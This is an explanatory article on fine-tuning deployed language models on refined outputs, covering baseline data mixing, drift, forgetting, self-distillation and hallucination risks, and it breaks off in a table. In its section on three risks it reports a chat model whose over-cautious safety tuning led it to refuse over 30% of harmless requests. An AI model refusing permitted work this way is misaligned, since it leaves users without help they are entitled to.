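# Fine-tuning a deployed model on its own refined outputs: distribution shift, mixing with baseline data and regression risk

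## What does it mean to train a model on its own refined outputs?

Fine-tuning on refined outputs updates a language model that is already in use, called the deployed model and written π0. The operator collects answers in which π0 did poorly, obtains a better version of each, called a refined output, and trains the model further to give that version when the same query comes again. The resulting model, πθ, replaces π0. The method is attractive because a product in use yields new queries and new mistakes every day, from the same users the model has to satisfy. But fine-tuning changes weights that every answer depends on, so a few thousand corrections can also alter answers that users had not complained about.

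### The refinement cycle

For example, a deployed model might be asked to summarise a long Reddit post and leave out the question the poster was asking. A reader gives feedback pointing out the omission. A refiner, which may be a person, another model or the deployed model itself, then uses the post, the first summary and the feedback to write several new summaries, and a selection step keeps the best. The operator discards the feedback and the first summary, then fine-tunes the model to raise the probability of the refined summary given the original post. The updated model has to produce the better summary from the post alone, so its weights must absorb whatever the feedback contributed.

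One example is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which has three steps: generate refinements from the query, the first answer and the feedback; choose the refinement that best incorporates the feedback; and fine-tune on that refinement given the query alone. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried a first version with only 100 pieces of feedback. They sampled 20 refinements of each summary and kept the one whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was closest to that of the feedback. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries 51% of the time over those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The figure was 44% for a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected summaries, but with only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of five points.

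Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test a year later in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They collected feedback from paid annotators on 5,000 summaries, generated five refinements of each, and used a language model to select the one that best incorporated the feedback. They then measured how often judges preferred each system's summary to a new human-written one. The model trained on refinements won 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for one trained on human summaries, 27.3% for one trained on the initial, unrefined summaries, and 22.5% for the model that wrote those initial summaries. The rates are lower than in 2022 partly because the new human summaries were better; judges preferred them to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. The lead over training on human summaries is small, given standard errors of about 1.7 points. The early result also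 did not hold at its original scale. With 100 pieces of crowdsourced feedback, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model that wrote the initial summaries.

In the same study, judges preferred a refined summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the refiner was given no feedback, 63.9% when it was given feedback, and 69.1% after selection. Even the selected refinements contained the most important point of the feedback only 57.4% of the time. Much of what a model learns from such targets is therefore general rewriting rather than the requested correction.

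In the experiment, the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-001 wrote both the first summaries and the refinements, but the model being trained was plain GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface did not allow fine-tuning of text-davinci-001. The outputs were therefore the trained model's "own" only in a loose sense, which limits how far the experiment carries over to a live product.

### The training loss and the basic terms

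The last step of the cycle is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given target answers. For a query x and a refined answer y, the loss is −log πθ(y | x), which falls as the model assigns y a higher probability. Scheurer and colleagues derive this loss from the goal of finding the model closest to an ideal distribution, p\*(y | x) ∝ exp(β R(y, x)). In this distribution, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its quality score R, and β sets how sharply the distribution favours good answers. They approximate the distribution with samples and let β grow without limit, which leaves only the best refinement of each answer and reduces the method to ordinary SFT on that refinement.

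"Closest" here means smallest KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over answers drawn from one distribution, of the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two distributions assign. It is zero when they agree, and otherwise its value depends on which distribution the answers are drawn from. The derivation uses it to measure the distance to an ideal, but an operator worried about side effects wants the distance from πθ back to π0. The SFT loss doesn't include that distance, so it doesn't penalize the model for departing from its earlier behaviour on other queries.

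Baseline data supplies the missing restraint. These are examples added to preserve existing behaviour, either original training data or uncorrected samples from the deployed model. The full loss is then a weighted sum:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_refined(θ) + λ · L_baseline(θ)

Each term is the average of −log πθ(y | x) over its own set of examples, and λ is the baseline share. ILF is the case λ = 0. In practice, a team sets λ by choosing how many examples of each kind to shuffle together, so 7,000 refined outputs and 3,000 baseline examples give λ = 0.3 if every example counts equally. Software that averages over tokens instead gives longer answers more weight, which changes the effective λ. When the baseline answers are samples from π0, the second term equals the KL divergence from π0 to πθ on the baseline queries plus a constant, so lowering it moves the new model towards the deployed one. When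 the baseline answers come from the original training data, lowering the term moves the new model towards the source of that data, which the deployed model may no longer resemble if it was trained further. In both cases, the term acts directly only on the model's answers to the baseline queries.

Drift is any change in the distribution of answers relative to π0, harmful or not. Forgetting is the loss of knowledge, skill or behaviour that the model showed before. A negative flip is a query that the model answered correctly before the update and wrongly after it. Averages can hide negative flips. If a model's test score rises from 80% to 82%, it may have gained correct answers on 7% of the questions and lost them on another 5%.

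Drift is also hard to predict by looking at the training data. Scheurer and colleagues expected refinements to move the model less than human summaries would, because GPT-3 assigned the refinements higher probability before fine-tuning, but the refinements moved it more. On text sampled from the fine-tuned models without a prompt, the KL divergence from the original GPT-3 was 1.10 nats (natural-log units) after training on refinements, 0.83 after uncorrected summaries and 0.55 after human summaries. The paper is inconsistent about whether uncorrected or human summaries caused more divergence, but its text and table both show the most for refinements.

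On-policy training uses answers sampled from the current model, while off-policy training uses answers fixed in advance or taken from another source. Refined outputs start as the model's own text, but they are off-policy because the refiner has changed them and the dataset stays fixed while the model's weights change. By contrast, the coding-tool company Cursor describes training its Composer model by reinforcement learning on live user interactions, with a new checkpoint every five hours.

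### Choices in setting up the cycle

A team must choose who refines the model's outputs. Annotators can rewrite bad answers to a guideline, a stronger model can do so more cheaply, or the deployed model can revise its own work, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where written principles guide the revision. Users also refine outputs, at no charge, when they edit drafts for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) formalises this last case. Its deployment log holds triples of query, answer and edited answer. A team can use the edited answer as a target for SFT or as the preferred half of a pair, or it can train the model to minimise the number of changes users make. Users often stop editing once a text is good enough, so SFT trains the model to reproduce any faults they left in, whereas a preference pair assumes only that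 the edit is better than the draft. The log also contains answers that users did not edit. Training on those amounts to adding baseline data from the deployed model, in a proportion that depends on how often users edit.

Teams also have to decide which answers to refine. ILF took feedback on every sampled summary, good or bad, but product teams usually look for failures. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes NVInfo, an internal assistant at the chipmaker NVIDIA with about 800 weekly users. From 495 thumbs-down ratings, the team identified 26 cases where the system had sent a query to the wrong specialist component and an estimated 16 where it had rephrased the query badly. These two faults became the targets for improvement, though they made up less than a tenth of the complaints. Training queries found this way are a narrow, unrepresentative sample of what users ask, so the distribution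 shift begins when the team selects them.

The choice of baseline data depends partly on what a team can access. A team that builds on another firm's open-weight model rarely has the original training set, so it must sample answers from π0 instead.

Finally, training can start from the deployed weights, or from an earlier checkpoint using all the refined outputs gathered so far. Scheurer and colleagues compared the two in a small experiment with 100 refinements per round. They judged both against a model trained on 300 first-round refinements. Three rounds of continued fine-tuning won 50.9% of comparisons, while a fresh start from GPT-3 on the pooled data from all three rounds won 55.6%. They suspect that continued training made the model forget earlier rounds. However, the fresh start had no advantage at two rounds (48.9% against 49.4%), and differences in training settings may explain part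 of the three-round gap.

### Two early deployment studies

Training chatbots on their own corrected mistakes predates ILF. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from a user's reply whether they were satisfied. If so, that reply became a new example of good conversation. If not, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored the response as feedback. Crowdworkers stood in for real users. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the model ranked the right reply first among 20 candidates, by the number of original human-to-human examples in the training set.

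| Added from deployment | 20k human dialogue | 40k | 60k | 131k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60k bot dialogue (user replies as targets) | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60k feedback | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Feedback on mistakes helped more than replies from conversations that were going well. On average, 20,000 feedback examples improved the bot about as much as 60,000 replies. Retraining the bot halfway through, so that the second half of the feedback addressed its current faults, raised accuracy slightly further, from 36.7% to 37.1%. The gains from the new data shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6 as the amount of original data grew, as expected when a learning curve flattens. The original examples stayed in the mixture throughout and the test measured the original task, so the study provides little evidence about forgetting.

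When Hancock and colleagues added about 33,000 of a chatbot's own replies as training targets alongside 20,000 human examples, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the replies that seemed to satisfy users, accuracy fell only to 22.7%. A bot this weak was mostly copying its own errors, so the result may not hold for a modern model whose answers are usually sound.

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used a model to generate corrections that users had not supplied. Users of the deployed chatbot BlenderBot 3 rated only 5–6% of its messages, so the researchers took a fully annotated set of conversations and hid 80% of the ratings and corrections to imitate that scarcity. They trained one model to classify replies as satisfactory or not. They trained a second to rewrite bad replies using the user's complaint, producing 60 candidates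 from which the classifier chose. They then retrained the earlier BlenderBot 2 on the corrected replies and the good ones.

The share of good responses in live conversations with crowdworkers rose from 33.2% to 41.9%, but the overall rating of the conversations did not rise (3.09 before, 3.06 after). Both measures improved, to 45.5% and 3.34, only when Shi and colleagues added DIRECTOR, a technique that also trains the model to avoid the bad replies. The generated corrections accounted for only part of the gain, since word overlap with human-written corrections on new topics was 18.5 with them in training and 17.9 without. The filter on the generated corrections was loose, and the classifier approved at least one candidate for 99.96% of the bad replies.

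### Current practice

Airbnb uses a similar cycle for notes that a model writes for its customer-support staff, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*. The company logs each note before and after a staff member edits it. Some edits reflect personal taste or the needs of one case, so a language model and a sample of human reviewers check them. A stronger model rewrites those that fail, and only pairs with a clear improvement enter the training set. The team trained the already fine-tuned model for one round on 8,000 examples with ORPO, which combines SFT on the better version with a penalty on the worse one.

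The overall quality score on 1,200 production conversations rose from 0.879 to 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from completeness, and conciseness did not change. Wu and colleagues mention no baseline data, and they tested the model only on summarisation. That is defensible for a model with a single job, but it means we don't know what else changed. Updates are also becoming more frequent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Agent-in-the-Loop* that, in a related Airbnb system for suggesting replies to customers, building staff feedback into daily work cut retraining cycles from months to weeks.

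*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's general chat model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank replies and rewrite poor ones, but much of the training set comes from rejection sampling, in which models write several answers to a real query and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the best. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint and is followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. The team mixes in Llama's own post-training data to maintain performance on general benchmarks. It tuned the mixing ratio carefully but does not disclose it.

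Benchmark scores still fell. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on the programming test MBPP, compared with 86.0%. General knowledge fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5% on MMLU. Over the same series of versions, the model became far better at its intended job, with the rate at which it broke a character's instructions dropping from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues publish no run without the Llama data, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the losses would have been without it, or which training stage caused them.

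### Three risks

Training on refined answers can change a model in unintended ways. A refined answer differs from the original in length, tone and layout as well as in the fault that prompted it, and SFT trains the model to imitate all of these differences. In ILF, the longest refinement beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the refinement chosen by the language-model judge did so 56% of the time. A model trained on well-liked refinements could therefore learn to write longer answers.

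The update can also destroy old behaviour. Only the baseline data protects skills that the refined outputs don't use, such as programming when the model is being trained for conversation.

Finally, the model can get worse on individual queries outside the corrected set, where the update was meant to change nothing, even if its average skill does not decline. At Meta, over-cautious safety tuning pushed refusals of harmless requests above 30% on internal test traffic in versions 5 and 6, and the rate was still around 20% at version 15.

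## What do refined answers teach besides the correction?

Fine-tuning on refined answers teaches the model the correction, along with whatever else sets the refined data apart from normal use. The queries are ones the model handled badly. The answers differ in length, tone and format from what the model would write. And the refiner usually worked from something the model won't have when a user asks a similar question, such as a critique, a worked solution or a retrieved document.

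### Failed queries and unfamiliar wording

A training set of only corrected failures has no examples of answers that needed no correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of that omission in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a related task where a model reviews its first answer to a problem and then gives a second. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of problems from the mathematics test MATH. After fine-tuning on cases where the second answer had corrected the first, it did so on 19.6%. When the researchers added cases in which both answers were right, the rate dropped to 2.2%, but successful corrections also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%. In a variant that paired wrong answers with separately sampled right ones, the same addition produced a model that never changed a right answer to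 a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

A model trained on refined outputs isn't given its first answer, so it has no such decision to make, but it can still overgeneralise in a similar way. For example, if every corrected answer had been too short, the refined data wouldn't show which answers were already long enough.

Refined answers can also teach the refiner's preferred wording. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2 + 2 correctly, but a refiner may consistently prefer one of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, SFT towards such a preference causes errors on tasks the model had mastered, even though every target is correct. Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers causes no such errors. The proof does not establish how much damage SFT does in practice.

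In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite reference solutions in their own words, then trained them on the rewrites. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 63.0% to 67.0% on MATH but fell from 61.4% to 53.2% on the programming test MBPP. They attribute the drop to phrases and templates that the rewrites kept from the reference solutions.

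The rewrites also moved further from the model's own wording as problems got harder. Tokens to which the original model assigned a probability below 40% made up 9.1% of the text for easy MATH problems and 12.9% for hard ones. A team that picks queries because the model failed on them will tend to pick hard ones. On those queries, the refiner relies most on outside help, and its answer is least like the model's own.

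### Answers written with the solution in view

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied the effect of missing information in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. They took 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time and had it solve them again with different amounts of help. They define the value of a piece of help, c, as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the ideal answer y\* to a problem x:

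I(y\*; c | x) = H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is zero when the model gets no help. It is highest when the model gets the full solution, including the reasoning, because shortening a text or generating a new one from it cannot add information about the answer. Kim and colleagues rank a solution without its reasoning below an answer the model wrote earlier while it could see the full solution. That part of the ordering doesn't follow from the mathematics, but the scores are consistent with it.

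| Help given | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Model's earlier answer, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The uncertainty words are ten markers such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Their number fell partly because the answers got shorter, but their rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution.

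To find out whether this affects ability, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and separately on 800 it had written with the full solution in view. They tested both versions on competition problems (AIME and AMC) and on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
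| Unguided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the unguided answers had little effect. Training on the guided answers lowered the model's AIME24 score by nearly two thirds and its score on the much easier MATH500 by 27 points. Kim and colleagues argue that a guided answer is brief because the solution has already ruled out the wrong approaches. The trained model imitates this directness without having the solution, so it commits to an approach too early and misses its own mistakes.

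The guided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unguided ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing expressed doubt from the effect of losing everything else in those 10,000 tokens. The same group ran the experiment without the hidden solution in a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026). They told five models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct answers from each, and trained each model on its own answers. AIME24 scores fell in all five, from 80.0 to 43.3 in the largest and from 13.3 to 6.7 in the weakest.

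These scores come from one attempt at 30 questions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that the random seed alone can move a score on such a short test by as much as 15 points. Three of the five declines are smaller than that. The paper that reports these scores also has no matching models trained on their ordinary answers. Still, the consistent direction suggests that an unusually confident style can do harm without any hidden information behind it.

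The loss also occurs when the model trains on text it has just written. In on-policy self-distillation, which some researchers propose as a remedy for forgetting, the model answers without the solution, and a copy of it that is given the solution scores each token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. When Kim and colleagues trained models with one version, SDPO, on 14,000 mathematics problems, AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 12% in Qwen3-8B. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost less when the copy was given the solution without its reasoning. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewards only correct final answers, raised that model's score from 54.7 to 56.0.

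In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ways to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that the two numbers read across sum to 999 and the three numbers read down sum to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8. It then left out the second condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The model trained with GRPO rechecked its constraints several times and got the right answer, 45.

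Kim and colleagues also tested the uncertainty words directly. They trained a model with GRPO but gave it a fixed penalty whenever it produced one of the ten markers, even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is causal evidence that discouraging such words can hurt performance, but it doesn't establish that the words account for most of the damage from hidden information.

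In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues had an informed copy of Qwen3-1.7B supervise either short, direct answers or long reasoning. With the same problems and solutions, supervising short answers improved the model's reasoning after training, while supervising long reasoning made it worse. The informed copy lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in both cases, so this pressure can't explain the difference. Relaxing the pressure also barely changed how often the model used those words. Pushing a model away from its informed copy didn't restore good reasoning either in an experiment in *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), where the model soon produced long-winded answers that were no better. The most likely explanation is that hidden information removes a process of trying and rejecting alternatives,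 and that the uncertainty words are only the most visible part of that process.

How much of this applies to refined outputs depends on the model. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), detailed hidden context reduces the number of points at which a reasoning model considers more than one continuation, but it has little effect on ordinary instruction-style answers. The summaries in ILF contained little exploratory reasoning to begin with, and a critique reveals less than a worked solution does. The risk is greatest when a team trains a reasoning model on traces that were rewritten with access to the correct answers.

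### Why chemistry improved and mathematics got worse

SDPO had earlier raised accuracy and shortened answers in chemistry, which seems to contradict the mathematics results. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions come from the same six. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests contain new types of problem. A model can drop its exploratory reasoning on a familiar type of problem, where the right method is always the same, but it needs it on an unfamiliar one.

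They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. SDPO quickly reached high training scores with 128 or fewer problems, with answers up to eight times shorter, but it fell behind GRPO with 512. The smallest training sets reduced performance on unseen competition problems the most, so quick success in training did not indicate a better model.

If this explanation is right, the chemistry models should also have got worse at other subjects. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they did. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy after training on chemistry alone.

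| Tested on | Before | After SDPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 |
| Biology | 30.5 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 30.6 | 59.1 |

After SDPO, the tool-use result varied widely between runs, but the materials science and physics results clearly fell. Training on biology, materials science or physics also lowered average accuracy in the other domains, and only training on tool use did not.

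The coding gains had a similar weakness. The original SDPO experiment used the same programming problems for training and testing, with some test cases held back. When Adhinarta and colleagues held out half of the problems instead, SDPO lowered three models' accuracy on them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9. The informed copy in these experiments saw one of the model's own successful answers rather than an expert's solution, so even modest help can narrow the range of problems a model handles well. A team that tests an update only on the kind of query it corrected would see the 77.7 but not the other results in the table.

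### Facts the model does not know

A refiner with a search tool can put facts into an answer that the deployed model doesn't know. Training on "The warranty lasts 18 months" may teach the model that fact, but it may also teach the model to state warranty periods confidently for products it knows nothing about. In an early controlled study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that as a model learned new facts through fine-tuning, it gave more false answers about things it had known before. They also found that fine-tuning mostly teaches models to use what they already know, and is a poor way to add knowledge.

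In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with newer models. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different example questions in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then trained on 8,000 facts of each kind. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy ended at 96%.

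One explanation is that the model learns to guess, because every training example rewards an answer. Another is that new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two by teaching the model about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with meaningless codes for names. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million with codes lowered it by no more than 4. Learned guessing should have done similar harm in both cases, so interference is the better explanation. In their mathematical account, a new fact disturbs an old one more when the model's internal representations of the two subjects overlap more. A refined answer about one product would therefore put facts about similar products most at risk.

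But the test covers only facts the model already knew, so it explains how a model loses old knowledge but not whether the model also becomes more willing to answer questions it knows nothing about. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples they trained on. The model will therefore probably answer such questions confidently if the refiner always did so in the training examples, but it may learn to express uncertainty if the refiner sometimes did.

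The damage is smaller with more typical data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The peak across their runs was 86.9%. In the experiments of *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing known facts back in only partly prevented the damage. A team can also check whether π0 can state each fact without the document, and remove the ones it can't before training. Gekhman and colleagues cautioned that this filtering still needed testing on long answers, where one paragraph may mix known and unknown claims.

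### Corrections that go out of date

Refined outputs correct the mistakes of the version that gave the original answers. After an update, the model makes different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to repair wrong answers from a fixed dataset. As training went on, the model got better at repairing the original model's answers, even on new problems, but worse at repairing its own.

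The same happened with code. Training raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at fixing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second, whereas the untrained model's accuracy had risen by 3.0. With reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts, accuracy rose by 12.2 points between attempts.

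Stale data probably does less harm when the training targets are refined outputs than when they contain a mistake and its repair, as reasoning traces often do. A refined output answers the query itself, so it remains valid whatever mistake the model would make now. But the selection of queries goes out of date. Some examples address faults that an earlier update has already removed, while newer faults have no examples. Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot gained little from fresher feedback, which suggests that this waste can be small.

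### What filters can catch

Training only on correct refined answers can still do harm. All 800 guided answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were correct, as were the 800 confident ones from each model in the companion paper. A true statement taken from a document also passes a correctness check, whether or not the model knew it. The check may also remove some useful doubt, because measurements in *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) indicate that wrong answers contain more uncertainty words than right ones. This effect seems minor, since the unguided answers had passed the same check and training on them did little harm.

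Length is a poor guide to whether an answer depends on missing information, although a length filter would have flagged the guided answers and can keep out needlessly long refinements. Kim and colleagues told the informed copy to reason in full and express as much uncertainty as it could. Its answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, but the model trained with this prompt still lost much of its mathematical ability. Conversely, GRPO shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning while the model's competition scores stayed roughly level.

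Style filters can remove unwanted layouts, stock phrases and explicit references to the feedback, but counts of hedging words are less reliable. In one experiment in *Purified OPSD* (2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse while its uses of "Wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 and other markers declined. A filter that required a minimum number of uncertainty words would have passed these answers. Models can also keep expressing caution that no longer matches how often their reasoning is wrong, as *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found in models trained on medical reasoning.

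A broader filter measures how close an answer is to the model's own wording, usually through perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. This catches borrowed phrasing, but corrections are often improbable too, since otherwise the model might have given them originally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a method that leaves improbable tokens out of training. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 55.6% on MBPP, slightly better than the 53.2% without the filter but below the original 61.4%.

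In their own method, an informed copy of the model ranks candidates for each token, and the method picks the highest-ranked one to which the uninformed model assigns a probability above 20%. If no candidate qualifies, it uses the informed copy's top candidate, so that necessary corrections survive. The score rose to 63.2%, but generating the training data requires running two copies of the model.

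Closeness to the model's own outputs is a weak test of whether a refined answer relies on information the model lacks. Even on the hardest MATH problems, the informed and uninformed copies of Llama 3.2 3B agreed on the most likely next token about 91% of the time. Each word of an answer can be likely under the model even when the answer leaves out the search the model would need to find it. Scheurer and colleagues also found with GPT-3 that fine-tuning on close answers doesn't guarantee a small change to the model.

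A team can avoid the problem by sampling new answers from π0 given the query alone and using the critique or solution only to judge which answers to keep. Kim and colleagues' unguided answers, which were of this kind, did little harm but brought no clear improvement. The approach yields no answers to train on for queries that the deployed model never gets right, which is where a refiner is most needed.

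## Why does correcting some answers change others?

Habits that the refined answers share, such as brevity or confidence, cause only some of the damage. Even a single correction can turn a correct answer to a seemingly unrelated query into a wrong one, because every answer depends on the same weights.

### Fixing one error at a time

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, measured this in three instruction-tuned models, BART0 (400 million parameters) and two sizes of FLAN-T5 (780 million and 3 billion). They collected questions that each model got wrong on tasks outside its training data, then fine-tuned the model on one of these questions with the right answer as the target, usually for 30 steps. After each fix, they retested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 of the tasks in its original training mix.

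One fix lowered BART0's score on the old examples by 8.0% on average, but lowered FLAN-T5's by less than 0.15%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a team can't assume that its own model will behave like either one.

The damage to FLAN-T5 grew when Jin and Ren fixed errors one after another in the same model, reaching 3.3% to 5.5% by the end. Later fixes also undid earlier ones. More than 95% of the fixes worked when they tested them immediately, but by the end the models gave the corrected answer to only 67% to 83% of the questions.

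### How a correction spreads through shared weights

Before choosing each word, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let f(x) be the scores for query x, and J(x) the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights θ. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on the corrected example i with respect to that example's scores. One training step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

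Δθ = −η J(x_i)ᵀ g_i

For a small step, the scores on any other example j change by roughly J(x_j) Δθ. With the kernel defined as Θ(x_j, x_i) = J(x_j) J(x_i)ᵀ, the changes on the two examples are

Δf(x_j) ≈ −η Θ(x_j, x_i) g_i

Δf(x_i) ≈ −η Θ(x_i, x_i) g_i

Solving the second line for g_i and substituting it into the first gives the relation that Jin and Ren use:

Δf(x_j) ≈ Θ(x_j, x_i) Θ(x_i, x_i)⁻¹ Δf(x_i)

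The scores on the old example therefore change by the change on the corrected example times a kernel term, which measures how much the two examples' scores depend on the same weights in the same way. If each example had only one score, the kernel term would be the inner product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the corrected example's gradient. This is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and one when they are identical.

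In one case, Jin and Ren trained FLAN-T5 to change its answer to a multiple-choice question from "Media Release" to "Behavior study". The question asked which of four options was not a type of research that could be used for evaluation. Afterwards, the model wrongly judged that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were not duplicates. The table shows the scores for the first word of each answer.

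| Word | Research question, before | After | Paraphrase question, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | | |
| Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | | |
| Not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −2.23 | −2.63 |

The fix sharply lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" on the research question, where neither word had any real chance of being the answer. About 8% of the fall in "not" and 11% of the fall in "duplicates" carried over to the paraphrase question. There, "duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07, and its slightly larger fall put it 0.07 behind. The answer changed because that lead was so small, and the same shift in scores would not have changed an answer with a wide lead.

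The relation is a first-order approximation, and 30 steps of training can take a model beyond the range where it holds. Calculating it exactly also takes too much computation when all the weights change, because it needs a separate backward pass for every vocabulary word at every position in the answer. When only the final layer is trained, the kernel depends in a simple way on the inner product of the model's internal representations of the two examples. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts do the most harm to old facts whose subjects the model represents similarly.

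When an update uses thousands of refined outputs, the change on an untouched query is, to first order, the sum of −η Θ(x_j, x_i) g_i over all the corrections. Corrections that push the query's scores in opposite directions partly cancel, while effects common to many corrections accumulate. A refiner's consistent preference for one phrase could therefore spread further than any individual correction.

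### Forecasting which answers will break

If a team can predict which answers a correction will break, it can protect them during training. Jin and Ren tried several ways to make this prediction. The simplest flags old examples that earlier fixes often broke, regardless of the new correction. Another uses a simplified, trainable version of the kernel relation to predict the new scores. The last trains a small model to represent each example as a vector, and predicts forgetting from the inner product of the old example's vector and the corrected example's vector.

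They scored forecasts by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that break with the share of broken examples that were flagged. The task is hard because only 1% to 10% of the old examples break. With all the weights trainable, the vector method scored 67.2 on BART0, compared with 57.2 for the simplified kernel and 55.8 for past frequency. On the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, the scores were 51.5, 40.9 and 48.4, in the same order. Much of the forecasts' accuracy therefore comes from identifying old answers that are likely to break after almost any update. Knowing which correction was made improves the forecast less, especially for FLAN-T5.

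Jin and Ren then used the forecasts for replay, which here means training the model to match its original outputs on old examples while it learns each correction. The table shows the percentage of the old score lost after a sequence of fixes. For the BART0 and smaller FLAN-T5 results, they trained all the weights. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

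| Old examples replayed | BART0 | FLAN-T5 780M | FLAN-T5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
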